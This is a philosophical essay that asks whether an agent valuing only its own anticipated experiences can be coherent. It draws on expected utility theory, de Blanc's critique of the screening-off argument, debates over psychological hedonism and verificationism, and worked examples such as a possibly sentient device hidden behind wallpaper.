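# Can an agent that values only its own anticipated experiences be coherent about what it cares for?

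## Utility functions, experiences and two puzzle cases

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in philosophy and economics. It describes an agent that assigns a utility, which is a number, to every possible outcome and a probability to every way the world might be, then picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The theory leaves open what an outcome is. On one view, an agent can care about how things stand in the world, including facts it will never learn, such as whether a stranger it once helped recovered from an illness. On a rival view, an agent can care only about experiences it expects to have, so the stranger's recovery matters to it only through the news it expects to receive and how it expects that news to feel. The first view is awkward because whether the agent gets some of what it wants may depend on facts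 that no evidence could ever show it. The second view seems to avoid this problem, but the question is whether it does, and whether an agent that followed it would be coherent.

### Expected utility and its axioms

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, imagines deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. She thinks the boat has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. The year is worth 200 units to her if it is and 20 if it is not, while staying in her home town is worth 100 either way. The boat therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which beats 100, and she should go. In general, for an act A and possible states of the world s,

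EU(A) = Σ p(s) · u(A, s),

where p(s) is the probability of the state and u(A, s) is the utility of what A leads to in that state.

An agent's utilities come from its attitude to gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with someone who likes a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is 0.75. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, and a scale from 1 to 5 with Bangkok at 4 would work equally well.

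The spacing between utilities can change which option is best, as an umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. The probability of rain is 0.6. If staying dry without an umbrella has utility 10, carrying the umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4.

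Why should anyone rank gambles by their expected utility? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer in terms of preferences alone. Call an option that yields various prizes with given probabilities a lottery. Their theorem concerns an agent whose preferences among lotteries meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the agent likes A at least as much as B, or B at least as much as A, or both (in which case it is indifferent).
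- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if it likes B at least as much as A, this stays true when someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third prize.

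An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique once its zero and unit are chosen.

Each axiom has critics. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left it with what it had at the start, minus the money. Independence is harder to defend, because of a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, a hundred numbered tickets decide the prize. Many people prefer 2,400 dollars for certain to a gamble that pays nothing on one ticket, 2,500 dollars on 33 and 2,400 dollars on 66. If the prize on those last 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Independence forbids this switch, because both options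 changed in the same way.

One reply is that the descriptions of the outcomes are incomplete. Getting nothing after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars comes with regret, and if "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing", the two choices no longer conflict. So whether a set of preferences breaks the axioms can depend on what the descriptions of outcomes include, which the axioms don't specify. According to Thoma, the theory doesn't prescribe particular ends for an agent and only rules out certain combinations of preferences. De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, gives the deliberately silly example of an agent that scores each possible future by how many people in it have ice cream cones. Its preferences would still satisfy all four axioms.

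If an agent may distinguish outcomes as finely as it likes, it can explain away almost any apparent inconsistency. Thoma reports that the philosopher John Broome addresses this by adding rational requirements of indifference, under which it is irrational to prefer one outcome to another in certain pairs, even though the two differ. The claim that an agent may value only its own experiences can be read as a very broad requirement of this kind, under which the agent must rank any two outcomes equally if they feel the same to it throughout. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not contain that requirement, so anyone who wants it has to argue for it separately.

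### What a utility function can depend on

The founders of the theory did not settle the matter either. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) extended expected utility to agents who must supply their own probabilities. He defined a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person" and suggested thinking of consequences as "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world". This sounds like the experience-based view, but in the same paragraph he allows consequences to involve the well-being of others and the will of God.

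Savage returned to the subject in a 1967 paper, which 園 (2001) quotes at length with a Japanese commentary in *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について*. Savage wrote that we informally think of consequences as what the person experiences, but he found this idea of pure experience "philosophically suspect" and of no practical use. In applications, a cash payment or a day's fishing has to stand in for it. He thought Richard Jeffrey's rival theory had the merit of not needing the concept. In Jeffrey's framework an agent ranks propositions, and a single ranking can include both propositions about the weather and propositions about the agent's own future mind. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives as examples that it rains, that I will pick up the pen, and that I will have a certain degree of belief at a certain time.

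A useful way to classify what an agent values is by whether it lies inside or outside the agent. There are then four basic candidates, though a utility function can also combine them.

| What utility depends on | Example |
|---|---|
| States of the world | How many people are alive |
| Percepts | The readings that arrive from a sensor |
| Actions | Never telling a lie, whatever follows |
| Internal states | Being calm, or being convinced of something |

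Any of these can be considered at a moment or over time. A parent who values bringing up a child values a history, and would not be content with a world in which a grown child simply appeared.

A percept is a signal that reaches the agent, whether or not the agent feels anything. A smoke detector, for example, receives percepts. An experience is a felt state, such as the sting of smoke in the eyes, and a system might receive percepts without ever having an experience. Experiences are among the internal states in the table, but not all internal states are experiences, since a person in dreamless sleep still has beliefs and memories.

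Mathematical work on idealised agents mostly works with percepts. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) has the agent send an action a and receive an observation o at each step. The utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each observation history, h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ). *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends such functions to infinite histories but requires them to be continuous in a suitable sense, because without some such condition there may be no best policy. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) likewise makes utility a function of the sequence of perceptions alone. His essay on the domain of utility, from the same year, attacked the doctrine that utility must take this form. The two positions are consistent because, as a reader of the essay remarked, people often adopt the assumption so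 that they can prove theorems.

A hidden state is a feature of the world that the observation history does not determine. If two possible worlds give the agent exactly the same percepts whatever it does, nothing it observes can change the ratio between the probabilities it assigns them. That ratio stays the same as in its prior, the probabilities it assigns before any observation.

A utility function is world-based if its value depends on how the world is, whether or not the agent ever finds out. It is experience-based if its value depends only on the agent's own experiences. If w is a complete possible history of the world and e(w) is the stream of experiences the agent has in it, an experience-based function has the form U(w) = v(e(w)) for some function v. If any two histories contain the same experiences for the agent but differ in utility, the function is world-based; otherwise it is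 experience-based.

The closest concept in the literature is de Blanc's perception-determined utility function, which depends only on the signals a mind receives from the world. His example, pleasure minus pain, conflates signals with experiences, since pleasure is felt and a signal need not be. The difference hardly matters for a healthy human, but it does when we ask whether a given system feels anything at all.

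### The experience, the anticipation and the belief

People arguing about experience-based value often confuse several things that usually occur together. Suppose a woman pays for a well in a village she will never visit. She expects to feel glad next year, when she learns by letter that the well is working. She also feels a glow this evening as she signs the cheque. And she wants to be sure that the well works.

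If she values the gladness she will feel next year, she values an anticipated experience, and this evening's glow is irrelevant. A pill that dulled her feelings tonight and wore off by morning would leave what she values intact. Someone who gives for the glow has a different aim, which is met before the digging starts. One reply to de Blanc's essay appeals to this kind of present pleasure, suggesting that a person who says she would die to save others may say so because she enjoys thinking of herself as that sort of person. That may be true, but it concerns what moves her as she speaks and does not show that she is after a later experience.

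If she instead values the belief itself, a well-forged letter is as good to her as a true one, even if being convinced never gives her any pleasure. But the forgery is worthless to her if she values the well itself, however happy the letter makes her.

The word "utility" also makes it easy to confuse what an agent values with what is good for that agent. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used it for pleasure or happiness, whereas decision theorists today mostly use it as a measure of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility stresses that these preferences need not be selfish. It cites the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed giving each person three rankings. The first reflects narrow self-interest, and the second adds sympathy, such as suffering at the sight of another's suffering. The third reflects commitments, which can lead someone to act against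 self-interest even when self-interest includes sympathy. One can consistently hold that nothing is good or bad for a person unless she feels it, and also that she can want and rationally pursue things she will never feel. For example, a parent who dies to save a child may be worse off for it and still have chosen what she valued most.

### The wallpaper case and the erasure case

Behind the wallpaper of a room sits a small sealed device. It is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences, above all pleasant or unpleasant ones, with probability 0.3. If it is sentient, it suffers from the cold. The occupant of the room can heat it, at a cost to herself of 2 units, and this spares a sentient device 10 units of suffering. Nobody will ever look behind the wallpaper, and nothing the occupant will ever perceive depends on whether the device feels anything. Counting the device's suffering equally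 with her own, the results are:

| | Device sentient (0.3) | Device not sentient (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat it | −2 | −2 |
| Leave it cold | −10 | 0 |

The device's sentience is a hidden state in the strict sense. If the occupant's utility function is world-based and includes the suffering of others, her choice depends on the 0.3 probability of sentience, which she can never check. If it is experience-based, the −10 drops out of the table, leaving only the 2 units.

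In the erasure case, the agent loses a fact about his own past. A patient must choose between two procedures of the same length. One causes moderate pain, which he will remember. The other causes extreme pain, after which a drug will erase every memory of it, and his body will carry no mark. Both pains would be his own experiences, so saying that he values only his own experiences does not determine which procedure he should prefer. He might count every experience when it occurs, whether or not he remembers it later (lifetime-experience utility), which favours the moderate pain. Or he might count only what he remembers at the end (final-memory utility), which favours the extreme pain. The observation history does not decide between these utility functions. It is a full record of the signals that reached him, so it contains the extreme pain even though he will have no access to that part of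 the record.

### Coherence at a time and over time

An agent is coherent at a time if its preferences at that moment satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Savage's axioms serve a similar purpose for agents who are not given probabilities. He saw them as a tool of self-criticism that lets a person "police his own potential decisions for incoherency", in the words of the 1967 paper that 園 reproduces. Both the occupant who heats the device and one who leaves it cold without concern can meet this modest standard.

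To be coherent over time, an agent must also not foreseeably want to overrule or rewrite its own later choices. The standard example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, is Ulysses. He would most like to sail past the sirens unbound and get home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay on their island for good, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. This is a sensible choice given what he expects of himself, and his preferences may be perfectly coherent both when he embarks and when he hears the song. They are inconsistent over time, though, because the earlier Ulysses has to stop the later one from acting on his preferences.

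The patient could end up in the same position. Suppose he chooses the extreme pain because he will not remember it, and foresees that he will beg the surgeon to stop once it starts. Then he has a reason to ask to be strapped down beforehand, even if his preferences at each moment satisfy all four axioms.

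## The argument that an agent can value only its own future experiences

The axioms of expected utility allow the occupant of the room to give weight to the suffering of a device she will never see. Some people think a more basic fact rules this out, namely that she can decide only with her own mind.

Their argument uses an idea from probability theory. X screens off Y from Z if, once we know X, learning Y tells us nothing more about Z. A person's state of mind seems to screen off the rest of the world from her decisions. If m is the state of her mind as she decides, x the state of everything outside it and a the act she chooses, then

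P(a | m, x) = P(a | m).

The woman who pays for a village well would be equally likely to sign the cheque whether or not there was water under the village, as long as her mind was in exactly the same state when she picked up her pen. The water can affect her choice only by first affecting her mind, for example through a surveyor's letter.

In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, de Blanc replies to an argument that starts from this fact and ends with a limit on what anyone can value. It has three steps:

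1. An agent's choice depends on the world only through the state of its mind when it chooses.
2. So the input to its utility function is a state of its mind, and not a state of the world.
3. So, when it compares options, it can compare only the experiences it anticipates from them.

If this argument worked, it would apply to every possible agent. No agent could have a world-based utility function, and an occupant who heated the device would have to be seeking some feeling of her own, whatever she believed about her motives.

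### Where the argument fails

De Blanc accepts that the calculation takes place in the agent's mind. He draws the agent's present mind as a big box containing small boxes, which stand for the minds the agent imagines having in the futures a plan might lead to. He thinks people who accept the argument confuse the big box with the small ones. The inputs to the calculation must be inside the big box, but the agent's picture of a future contains more than a picture of its own future mind, and the agent can score any part of that picture.

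The same point holds in symbols. The agent's present state of mind m determines two things: the probability p(w | a) that the agent gives to each complete history w if it does a, and the utility function U by which it scores those histories. It then picks the act with the highest expected utility,

Σ p(w | a) · U(w).

Since m determines everything in this formula, the choice depends on the world only through m. This is true whether U depends on the agent's own experiences, the number of people alive, or any other features of w.

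The wallpaper case is a counterexample to the argument. An occupant who counts the device's suffering gives heating it a value of −2 and leaving it cold a value of 0.3 × (−10) = −3, so she heats it. An occupant who counts only her own experiences gives heating it −2 and leaving it cold 0, so she leaves it cold. Each calculates these values in her mind, so neither would choose differently if the device's true condition changed while her mind stayed the same. Both occupants' choices therefore depend on the world only through their minds, but the first occupant considers more than her own anticipated experiences.

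The phrase "a state of its mind" in step 2 is ambiguous. If it means the agent's present thoughts about the outcomes, step 2 is true, but those thoughts can be about wells and devices, so step 3 doesn't follow. If it means the agent's future state of mind, step 3 follows, but nothing in step 1 supports step 2.

The argument would also rule out valuing one's own future experiences. Tonight the woman has only a thought of next year's gladness, just as she has only a thought of the well. If she could not value the well because it lies outside her present mind, she could not value the gladness either, and could value only her feelings as she signs.

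One reader of de Blanc's essay defended the argument by saying that an agent knows the world only through its senses, so it must reconstruct any state of the world from its percepts before scoring it. But scoring a reconstructed well is still different from scoring a feeling. The defence does raise the separate question of whether functions of world states reduce to functions of observations.

### The older argument about pleasure

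Philosophers had argued about a similar mistake for centuries. Psychological hedonism is the view that each person ultimately desires only her own pleasure and the absence of pain, and desires everything else as a means to these. It is a version of psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately seek only their own good, whatever that is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, the only major philosophers who clearly held such views were Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham, and neither offered much argument for them. Psychological hedonism is about human beings, not every possible agent, so it could be true of us even though the screening-off argument fails.

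People often support this view by pointing out that I always act from my own desires and concluding that I always seek my own satisfaction. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, objects that the premise is a truism. My motives are all mine, but whether a motive is selfish depends on its aim, and I can desire someone else's good. The hedonist infers what a desire is for from whose desire it is. The screening-off argument relies on a similar inference, from where the calculation happens to what it is about.

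The philosopher G. E. Moore comes even closer to de Blanc's point in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). In his example, he wants a glass of port. He says the idea of drinking it gives him a pleasure now, which helps to produce the desire. He is willing to grant that some such pleasure is among the causes of every desire. But he already has that pleasure before he has touched the wine, so it can't be what he wants. Anyone who thinks it is has confused "a pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure", a phrase Moore borrows from F. H. Bradley.

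Recent work on emotion fits Moore's guess about causes quite well. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) says that people imagine their alternatives, respond to each with some pleasure or displeasure, and generally choose the one they respond to most favorably, unless it conflicts with their existing goals. Whether this supports hedonism depends on what pleasure is. On one theory, pleasure is an instruction to get more of the experience it belongs to. Carruthers accepts that if this theory is right and all decisions rest on such feelings, then every decision aims at some experience for oneself. He defends a rival theory, on which pleasure represents its object as valuable. The woman's pleasure at the thought of a working well would then be about the well. In a later book, *Human Motives*, he argues that people can find an option attractive without expecting it to bring them pleasure, and that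 this leaves room for genuine altruism.

### Butler's objection

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, gave the most famous reply to hedonism in the eighteenth century. His *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* distinguishes self-love, a general desire for our own happiness, from particular appetites and passions, which aim at things outside us. He argues that eating food would give us no more delight than swallowing a stone if we had no more appetite for one than for the other. We enjoy getting something because we already wanted it, so he concludes that we must want things other than enjoyment.

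Feinberg applies this to a story, possibly invented, about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish when they passed a sow whose piglets were drowning in the mud. He stopped the coach and pulled them out. When the passenger asked where the selfishness came in, Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. Feinberg asks how the rescue could have given Lincoln peace of mind if he hadn't cared about the pigs.

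This sounds decisive, but Sober (1992) found a gap in it. Butler's premises are about what people want, while hedonism is about why they want it. A man can want his dinner, and enjoy it only because he wanted it, and still have come to want it in the first place because he expected to enjoy it. The hedonist's chain of causes is:

desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure.

Butler establishes the last three links but doesn't address the first. The Lincoln story has a separate weakness. Someone who just couldn't stand the squealing would also have got peace of mind from rescuing the pigs, without wanting anything for their sake.

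The Scottish judge Lord Kames gave a version of Butler's argument in 1751, but it doesn't close the gap. He reasoned that a kind deed will gratify me only if I want to do it, so I have no prospect of gratification until I have the desire, and the prospect can't have produced the desire. But as Tilley (2018) shows in *Butler's Stone*, I can expect to enjoy something before I want it, perhaps because a friend I trust recommends it or because it resembles things I have enjoyed.

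Tilley thinks that Butler's premise is still useful because it undermines a popular inference. We usually feel pleased when we get what we want, and many people take this as a sign that we wanted the pleasure. But if we are pleased because we got what we wanted, we can't tell from the pleasure how we came to want it. A runner who hoped to finish in the top three is happy to come second, whether she entered the race for the love of running or for the thrill she expected at the finish. William James similarly pointed out that an ocean liner burns coal throughout every crossing, though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

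Yudkowsky (2007), in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, argues that all value reduces to happiness only if happiness is the sole thing that counts in every decision, not just a factor in most decisions or the most important factor in all of them. When he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he feels less pain, but that may not be his only reason for taking it, or even his main one. He reports that happiness is not the only thing he values. When the futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would eventually provide a better version of the joy of scientific discovery than science does, Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them.

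His refusal is not an argument that Stock should refuse too. He also does not claim to value things apart from all experience. He would see no value in beautiful pictures on a screensaver that nobody ever saw. For him, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it. This kind of utility function is world-based because it ranks a real discovery above a pill that brings the same joy.

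### Dying for other people

A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him seems to care about something he will not live to experience. The hedonist in de Blanc's essay answers that the soldier expects enough satisfaction in his last moments to outweigh the rest of his life.

Suppose he would otherwise live for another forty years and be awake for sixteen hours a day, or about 840 million waking seconds. If his life would be pleasant on balance, he would need pleasure about 280 million times as intense as his average in the three seconds before the explosion to make up for losing those years. De Blanc doubts that a human brain can produce pleasure that intense. He suspects that our brains register joy and pain in something like tally marks instead of digits, which would keep the totals small, though he admits he has no good reference for the idea.

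The hedonist can give a better account by including the guilt the soldier would feel if he did not jump. Let S be the pleasure minus pain of the soldier's last moments if he jumps, and L the pleasure minus pain of the rest of his life if he does not. He should jump if S is greater than L. If years of guilt would make the rest of his life more painful than pleasant, L is negative, and he should jump even if he feels nothing as he jumps.

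Some soldiers may think this way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) points out that there is no reason to suppose they all do. A second objection is that guilt may presuppose a desire to do what is right. This has the same weakness as Butler's argument, because a strict upbringing could leave someone with a dread of guilt and no other concern for doing right.

Another version appeals to self-image. The reader of de Blanc's essay who thought that people enjoy seeing themselves as willing to die for others added that, when the moment came, losing that self-image would seem worse than dying. If the soldier dreads a lifetime of knowing that he is a coward, we have already counted that in L. If the thought of holding back hurts him now, the pain may cause him to jump without being what he aims at, like the pleasure in the idea of port in Moore's example. Or he might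 jump to stop the pain, but then he should be equally satisfied with anything else that would stop it as quickly.

People also give up their own good for reasons that aren't noble. Butler noticed that they rush to certain ruin to destroy an enemy as well as to save a friend. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants chimpanzees to hold a tea party in a cathedral, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he might arrange in his will for it to take place after his death. He won't be there to enjoy the party, and it would be strange to insist that he must be avoiding guilt. A hedonist could still say that the man enjoys looking forward to it.

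### Whether any behaviour could refute the hedonist

In 1978 Feinberg argued that hedonists who explain away altruism as self-deception make no logical mistake but lack the evidence for such a sweeping claim. Over the following decades, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues investigated why people who feel more empathy for someone in need are more likely to help. They tested selfish explanations against the hypothesis that empathy makes people want the other person to be better off for that person's own sake.

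| If people with high empathy help in order to... | ...they should help less when |
|---|---|
| stop their own distress | they have an easy way to stop it without helping |
| avoid punishment by others | they believe that nobody will know what they did |
| avoid guilt | they believe that few other people volunteered |

People with high empathy did not help less in any of these conditions. Batson also tested whether they help in order to feel pleased with themselves. Their mood depended on whether they thought the person still needed help, not on whether they had given the help themselves.

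The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the experiments very bad news for psychological egoism, while allowing for some doubts. Participants may not have believed that leaving the room would end their distress, although a later experiment that tested this also favoured Batson. The experiments studied helping, and nobody can run a version in which people fall on grenades to save others. But hedonism is a claim about all of everyone's ultimate desires, so a single exception would refute it.

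Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson add an argument from evolution. A parent who cares for a child only to relieve her own pain must notice the child's distress, feel enough pain about it, and believe that helping is the best way to end that pain. A parent who wants the child to be well does not need those steps, so natural selection should have favoured her as the more reliable carer. This is weaker evidence than Batson's, because a direct desire for the child's welfare might be too weak to outweigh other desires, while an indirect mechanism driven by strong feelings might produce more care.

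A hedonist can escape all of this by never saying in advance how much satisfaction, S, an act will bring. Nobody else can observe S, and if we set its value after the event, the theory fits any behaviour. We would conclude that S was greater than L because the soldier jumped, but we could just as easily have concluded that it was smaller if he had stayed where he was. One reader of *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* readily accepted this. He thought happiness must be the final reason for any action as a matter of convention, and compared it to writing QED at the end of a proof.

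This usage protects the claim from refutation, but also erases the difference between selfish and unselfish acts. A second soldier who pushes someone else onto the grenade to protect himself would be no more selfish than the first, because both do what they most want to do. Butler had already complained that if we call every motive self-love, we will need new words to distinguish acting for one's own advantage from facing ruin for a friend.

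The hedonist also loses the view's original appeal, which was that it was supposed to let an agent ignore facts it could never detect. If "satisfaction" means getting whatever one wants, the occupant who heats the device is also pursuing her own satisfaction. She gets it only if the device is sentient and she has spared it some suffering, so her choice still depends on a fact behind the wallpaper that she can never detect.

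Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism" is a more modest alternative. It holds that people seldom act unselfishly, and that when they do, it is usually because the sacrifice is small and the benefit to others large, or because they are helping family, friends or a favourite cause. This is plausible, and evidence could count against it. But if it is true, people sometimes value things other than their own experiences, so it is possible for an agent to do so.

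### Whether valuing only experience is a mistake

An agent that values only its own experiences could agree with everything de Blanc wrote and keep its values. He attacked an argument that no other values are possible, and an agent can value only its own experiences without relying on that argument. One reader of the essay made this complaint, observing that a utility function that counted only the paperclips in someone's field of vision would be perfectly coherent even though it ignored the rest of the universe.

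Another objection is that valuing only one's own experiences is self-defeating. Butler thought that happiness consists in satisfying particular passions, so a person with no passion except self-love would have nothing to be happy about. Feinberg describes Jones, who wants only to be happy and is bored by knowledge, nature, art, sport and other people, and argues that he is bound to fail. This is a problem for anyone who recommends such a life. But some pleasures don't depend on a prior desire. Jones could presumably enjoy a cool breeze, which is Tilley's example.

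Jones could also take Feinberg's advice. If the way to be happy is to care about something other than happiness, he has a reason to take up a sport or a cause and hope that he comes to love it for its own sake. If he succeeds, he will value things beyond his own experiences, even though he took up the sport or cause because he valued only those experiences.

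## Whether facts that leave no trace can matter to an agent

The occupant of the room can decide only with her own mind, but she can still care about the device behind the wallpaper. Someone could object that she has nothing there to care about. If nobody will ever observe anything that depends on whether the device suffers, then perhaps "it suffers" and "it does not suffer" describe the same situation, and her 0.3 is not the probability of anything.

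This objection relies on verificationism, the view that a factual claim means no more than the observations that would confirm or refute it. The argument goes like this:

1. The meaning of a claim is the difference its truth makes to experience.
2. Whether the device is sentient makes no difference to experience.
3. So the claim that it is sentient has no meaning, and nobody can care whether it is true.

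An experience-based utility function gives two histories, w₁ and w₂, the same utility whenever they contain the same experiences for the agent. The verificationist says that w₁ and w₂ are then the same history. If so, every utility function is experience-based, because no two distinct histories contain the same experiences for the agent. This would not make anyone selfish. The woman who pays for a well could still want it to work for the villagers' sake, as long as its working eventually affected her experiences.

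### Whose experience counts

The argument is unclear about whose experience counts. If anyone's does, step 2 assumes too much, because a device that suffers has an experience that an unfeeling device lacks. James makes a similar point about headaches in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), where he defends pragmatism, his view that the truth of an idea consists in how it works out in experience, against its critics. Another man's headache is beyond my experience, and I know of it only from his expression and what he tells me. But he feels it, so it isn't beyond human experience in general.

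We could save step 2 by counting only the agent's own experiences, but this would get rid of far more than the device. A claim that the person across the table has a headache would then be a claim about the winces and groans the agent will see and hear.

G. F. Stout had raised this problem in 1897, in a review of James's ally F. C. S. Schiller. He argued that Schiller could postulate another man's headache only because the postulate was useful to him, so his concern for other people would become disguised self-interest. James answers that what satisfies us is to believe in a feeling that really exists. If disbelief would make the world "cold, dull, and heartless", as Stout said, then by pragmatist standards disbelief doesn't work. This gives a pragmatist a motive to keep believing in headaches, but no way to find out whether a particular head hurts. James treats that as a separate question,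 about natural fact rather than the meaning of truth.

Edgar A. Singer Jr. took a third option, which is to count only what several people could observe. Dennen (2022), in *Mind as an Experimental Object*, sets out the five postulates that Singer published in 1930. According to these, a question of fact is meaningless if experience can't answer it, and experience can't answer it if experiment can't. Singer ruled out questions such as "Is there a sensation?" when only the person who has the sensation is in a position to say.

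This standard rules out any feeling in the device that no experiment could reveal, but it also rules out the private feelings that an experience-based agent wants for herself. She can't use a public standard to dismiss the device's pain and then rank her own options by a pleasure that only she can detect.

James and Singer both considered what someone could observe as well as what someone will. James compares an idea's verifiability to a man's mortality, which he has before he dies. Dennen explains that for Singer a mind consists mostly of "virtual behavior", which is what we would have reason to expect if we tried certain experiments. Suppose the occupant cannot get behind the wallpaper, and a builder with a saw could cut through it and test the device, but no builder will ever come. By either man's standard, it is still meaningful to ask whether the device has a mind. The occupant would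 then care about a meaningful fact that she will never learn, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

### Meaning without a test of its own

In the remaining case, no test by anyone could settle whether the device feels. Step 2 may then be true, if we set aside the device's own experience, and the argument depends on step 1.

In the first half of the twentieth century, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel applied something like step 1 to psychology. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, they took temperature measurement as their model. Saying that it is 23.4 degrees means that the mercury is level with a certain mark and that other instruments would give matching readings. Likewise, they took "Paul has a toothache" to be short for a list of statements, such as that Paul weeps, makes certain gestures, and answers "I have a toothache" when asked what is wrong.

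Nobody managed to complete such a list. A paralysed man can be in pain without weeping or gesturing. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but suppress every sign of it for ideological reasons. A perfect actor could show every sign and feel nothing. One could add "unless he wants to hide it" to the list, but wanting is another mental state, which needs its own list.

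Carnap and Hempel eventually gave up verificationism about single statements. They came to think that psychological terms work like the theoretical terms of physics, which are only loosely connected to observation and get their meaning partly from the rest of the theory. On this view, a statement can be meaningful without a test of its own if it belongs to a theory we can test in other ways. "The device is in pain" might be such a statement.

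Step 1 also fails its own test, since it is hard to think of an observation that would confirm it. Its defenders can present it as a recommendation about how to use the word "meaning". But a recommended definition seems a poor reason for the occupant to stop worrying about the device.

### Implied and additional invisibles

If some unobservable facts are real, we need a way to tell which ones to believe in. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes one in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. He imagines sending a photon, a particle of light, into the empty space between clusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, after some point the photon can never affect us again, even if aliens caught it and raced back to tell us. He asks whether we should believe it disappears at that moment.

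It would be strange if a photon ceased to exist when it passed out of our reach, because it would have to break the conservation of energy at exactly that moment. But believing in things we can't detect may seem to violate Occam's razor, the principle that we should not multiply entities beyond necessity. Yudkowsky recalls reading, though he couldn't find a source, that people once used the razor to argue against the idea that the Milky Way is made of millions of stars.

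He replies that the razor, properly stated, penalises complicated laws, not large numbers of things. In Solomonoff induction, one formal version of the razor, a theory's complexity is the length of the computer program needed to simulate the universe it describes. A theory that takes 100 bits to write down is one of about 2¹⁰⁰ of that length, so it starts with a probability of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and needs about 100 bits of evidence to make up for this. Adding a billion galaxies that obey the same equations makes the program use more memory but doesn't make it longer. Adding a rule that deletes photons once they leave our reach would make it longer.

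So we don't have to assign the photon's survival a probability of its own. If L is the claim that the known laws of physics are true and C the claim that the photon continues to exist, then L implies C, and

P(C) ≥ P(L).

All the experiments that support the laws also support the photon's survival, which Yudkowsky calls an implied invisible. He contrasts this with an additional invisible, such as the photon hitting a speck of dust on its way out. The laws permit the collision but don't imply it, and no evidence favours it. He advises leaving the probability of an additional invisible at whatever it was before any evidence came in and, for practical purposes, not bothering to have beliefs about it.

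His example of why this matters is a spaceship that leaves for a distant supercluster at nearly the speed of light. By the time its passengers found a colony, they will be too far away for any message to reach us. Suppose an altruist thinks the laws hold with probability 0.95, gives the colony an even chance of flourishing if they do, and values a flourishing colony at 1,000 units. If launching the ship means giving up 100 units, the launch has a net value to her of at least 0.95 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 375 units. Someone who values only his own experiences would give up the same 100 units and gain only whatever he enjoyed about the launch.

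Yudkowsky admits that his advice can fail in theory, though he can't think of a case where it fails in practice. His example is a claim that if anyone says the word "Niblick", invisible demons will torture 3↑↑↑3 people somewhere we can never check. That number is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than seven trillion levels high, and no reasonable prior is small enough to cancel it. An agent whose utility falls without limit as the number of victims grows would have to avoid the word, although an agent with bounded utility might not.

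### Where another being's sentience falls

A physicalist thinks that the physical facts determine all the facts, including who feels what. For her, other people's pain is an "implied invisible", something she can't observe but whose existence follows from her other beliefs. She knows from her own case that certain injuries hurt, and she has good evidence that other people have nervous systems like hers. If pain is a process in such a nervous system, then other people are in pain whenever that process occurs in them.

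The device is a harder case. Suppose two theories fit everything we know about human pain. One identifies pain with a kind of activity in nerve cells, and the other with a pattern of computation that could occur in any material. They agree about every human being but disagree about a device made of silicon. A physicalist could know the position of every atom behind the wallpaper and still not know which theory is right. She also thinks that the correct theory is necessarily true, which would make one column of the occupant's table impossible. Her probability of 0.3 is then like a mathematician's probability for an unproved conjecture. It can still guide her choice because she doesn't know which column is impossible.

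A dualist thinks that experience is something over and above the physical facts. She can still avoid counting every mind but her own as an additional invisible if she believes in general laws that connect physical states with experiences. Such a law lengthens the program that describes the universe only once, however many minds it covers. Given the law, her neighbour's physical state implies her neighbour's pain, and suspecting that this one neighbour feels nothing is like suspecting that the photon hit a speck of dust. But as with the physicalist's theories, different laws could have the same implications for human beings and different implications for the device. And if she thinks that experiences have no physical effects, she can't choose between the laws by watching how the device behaves.

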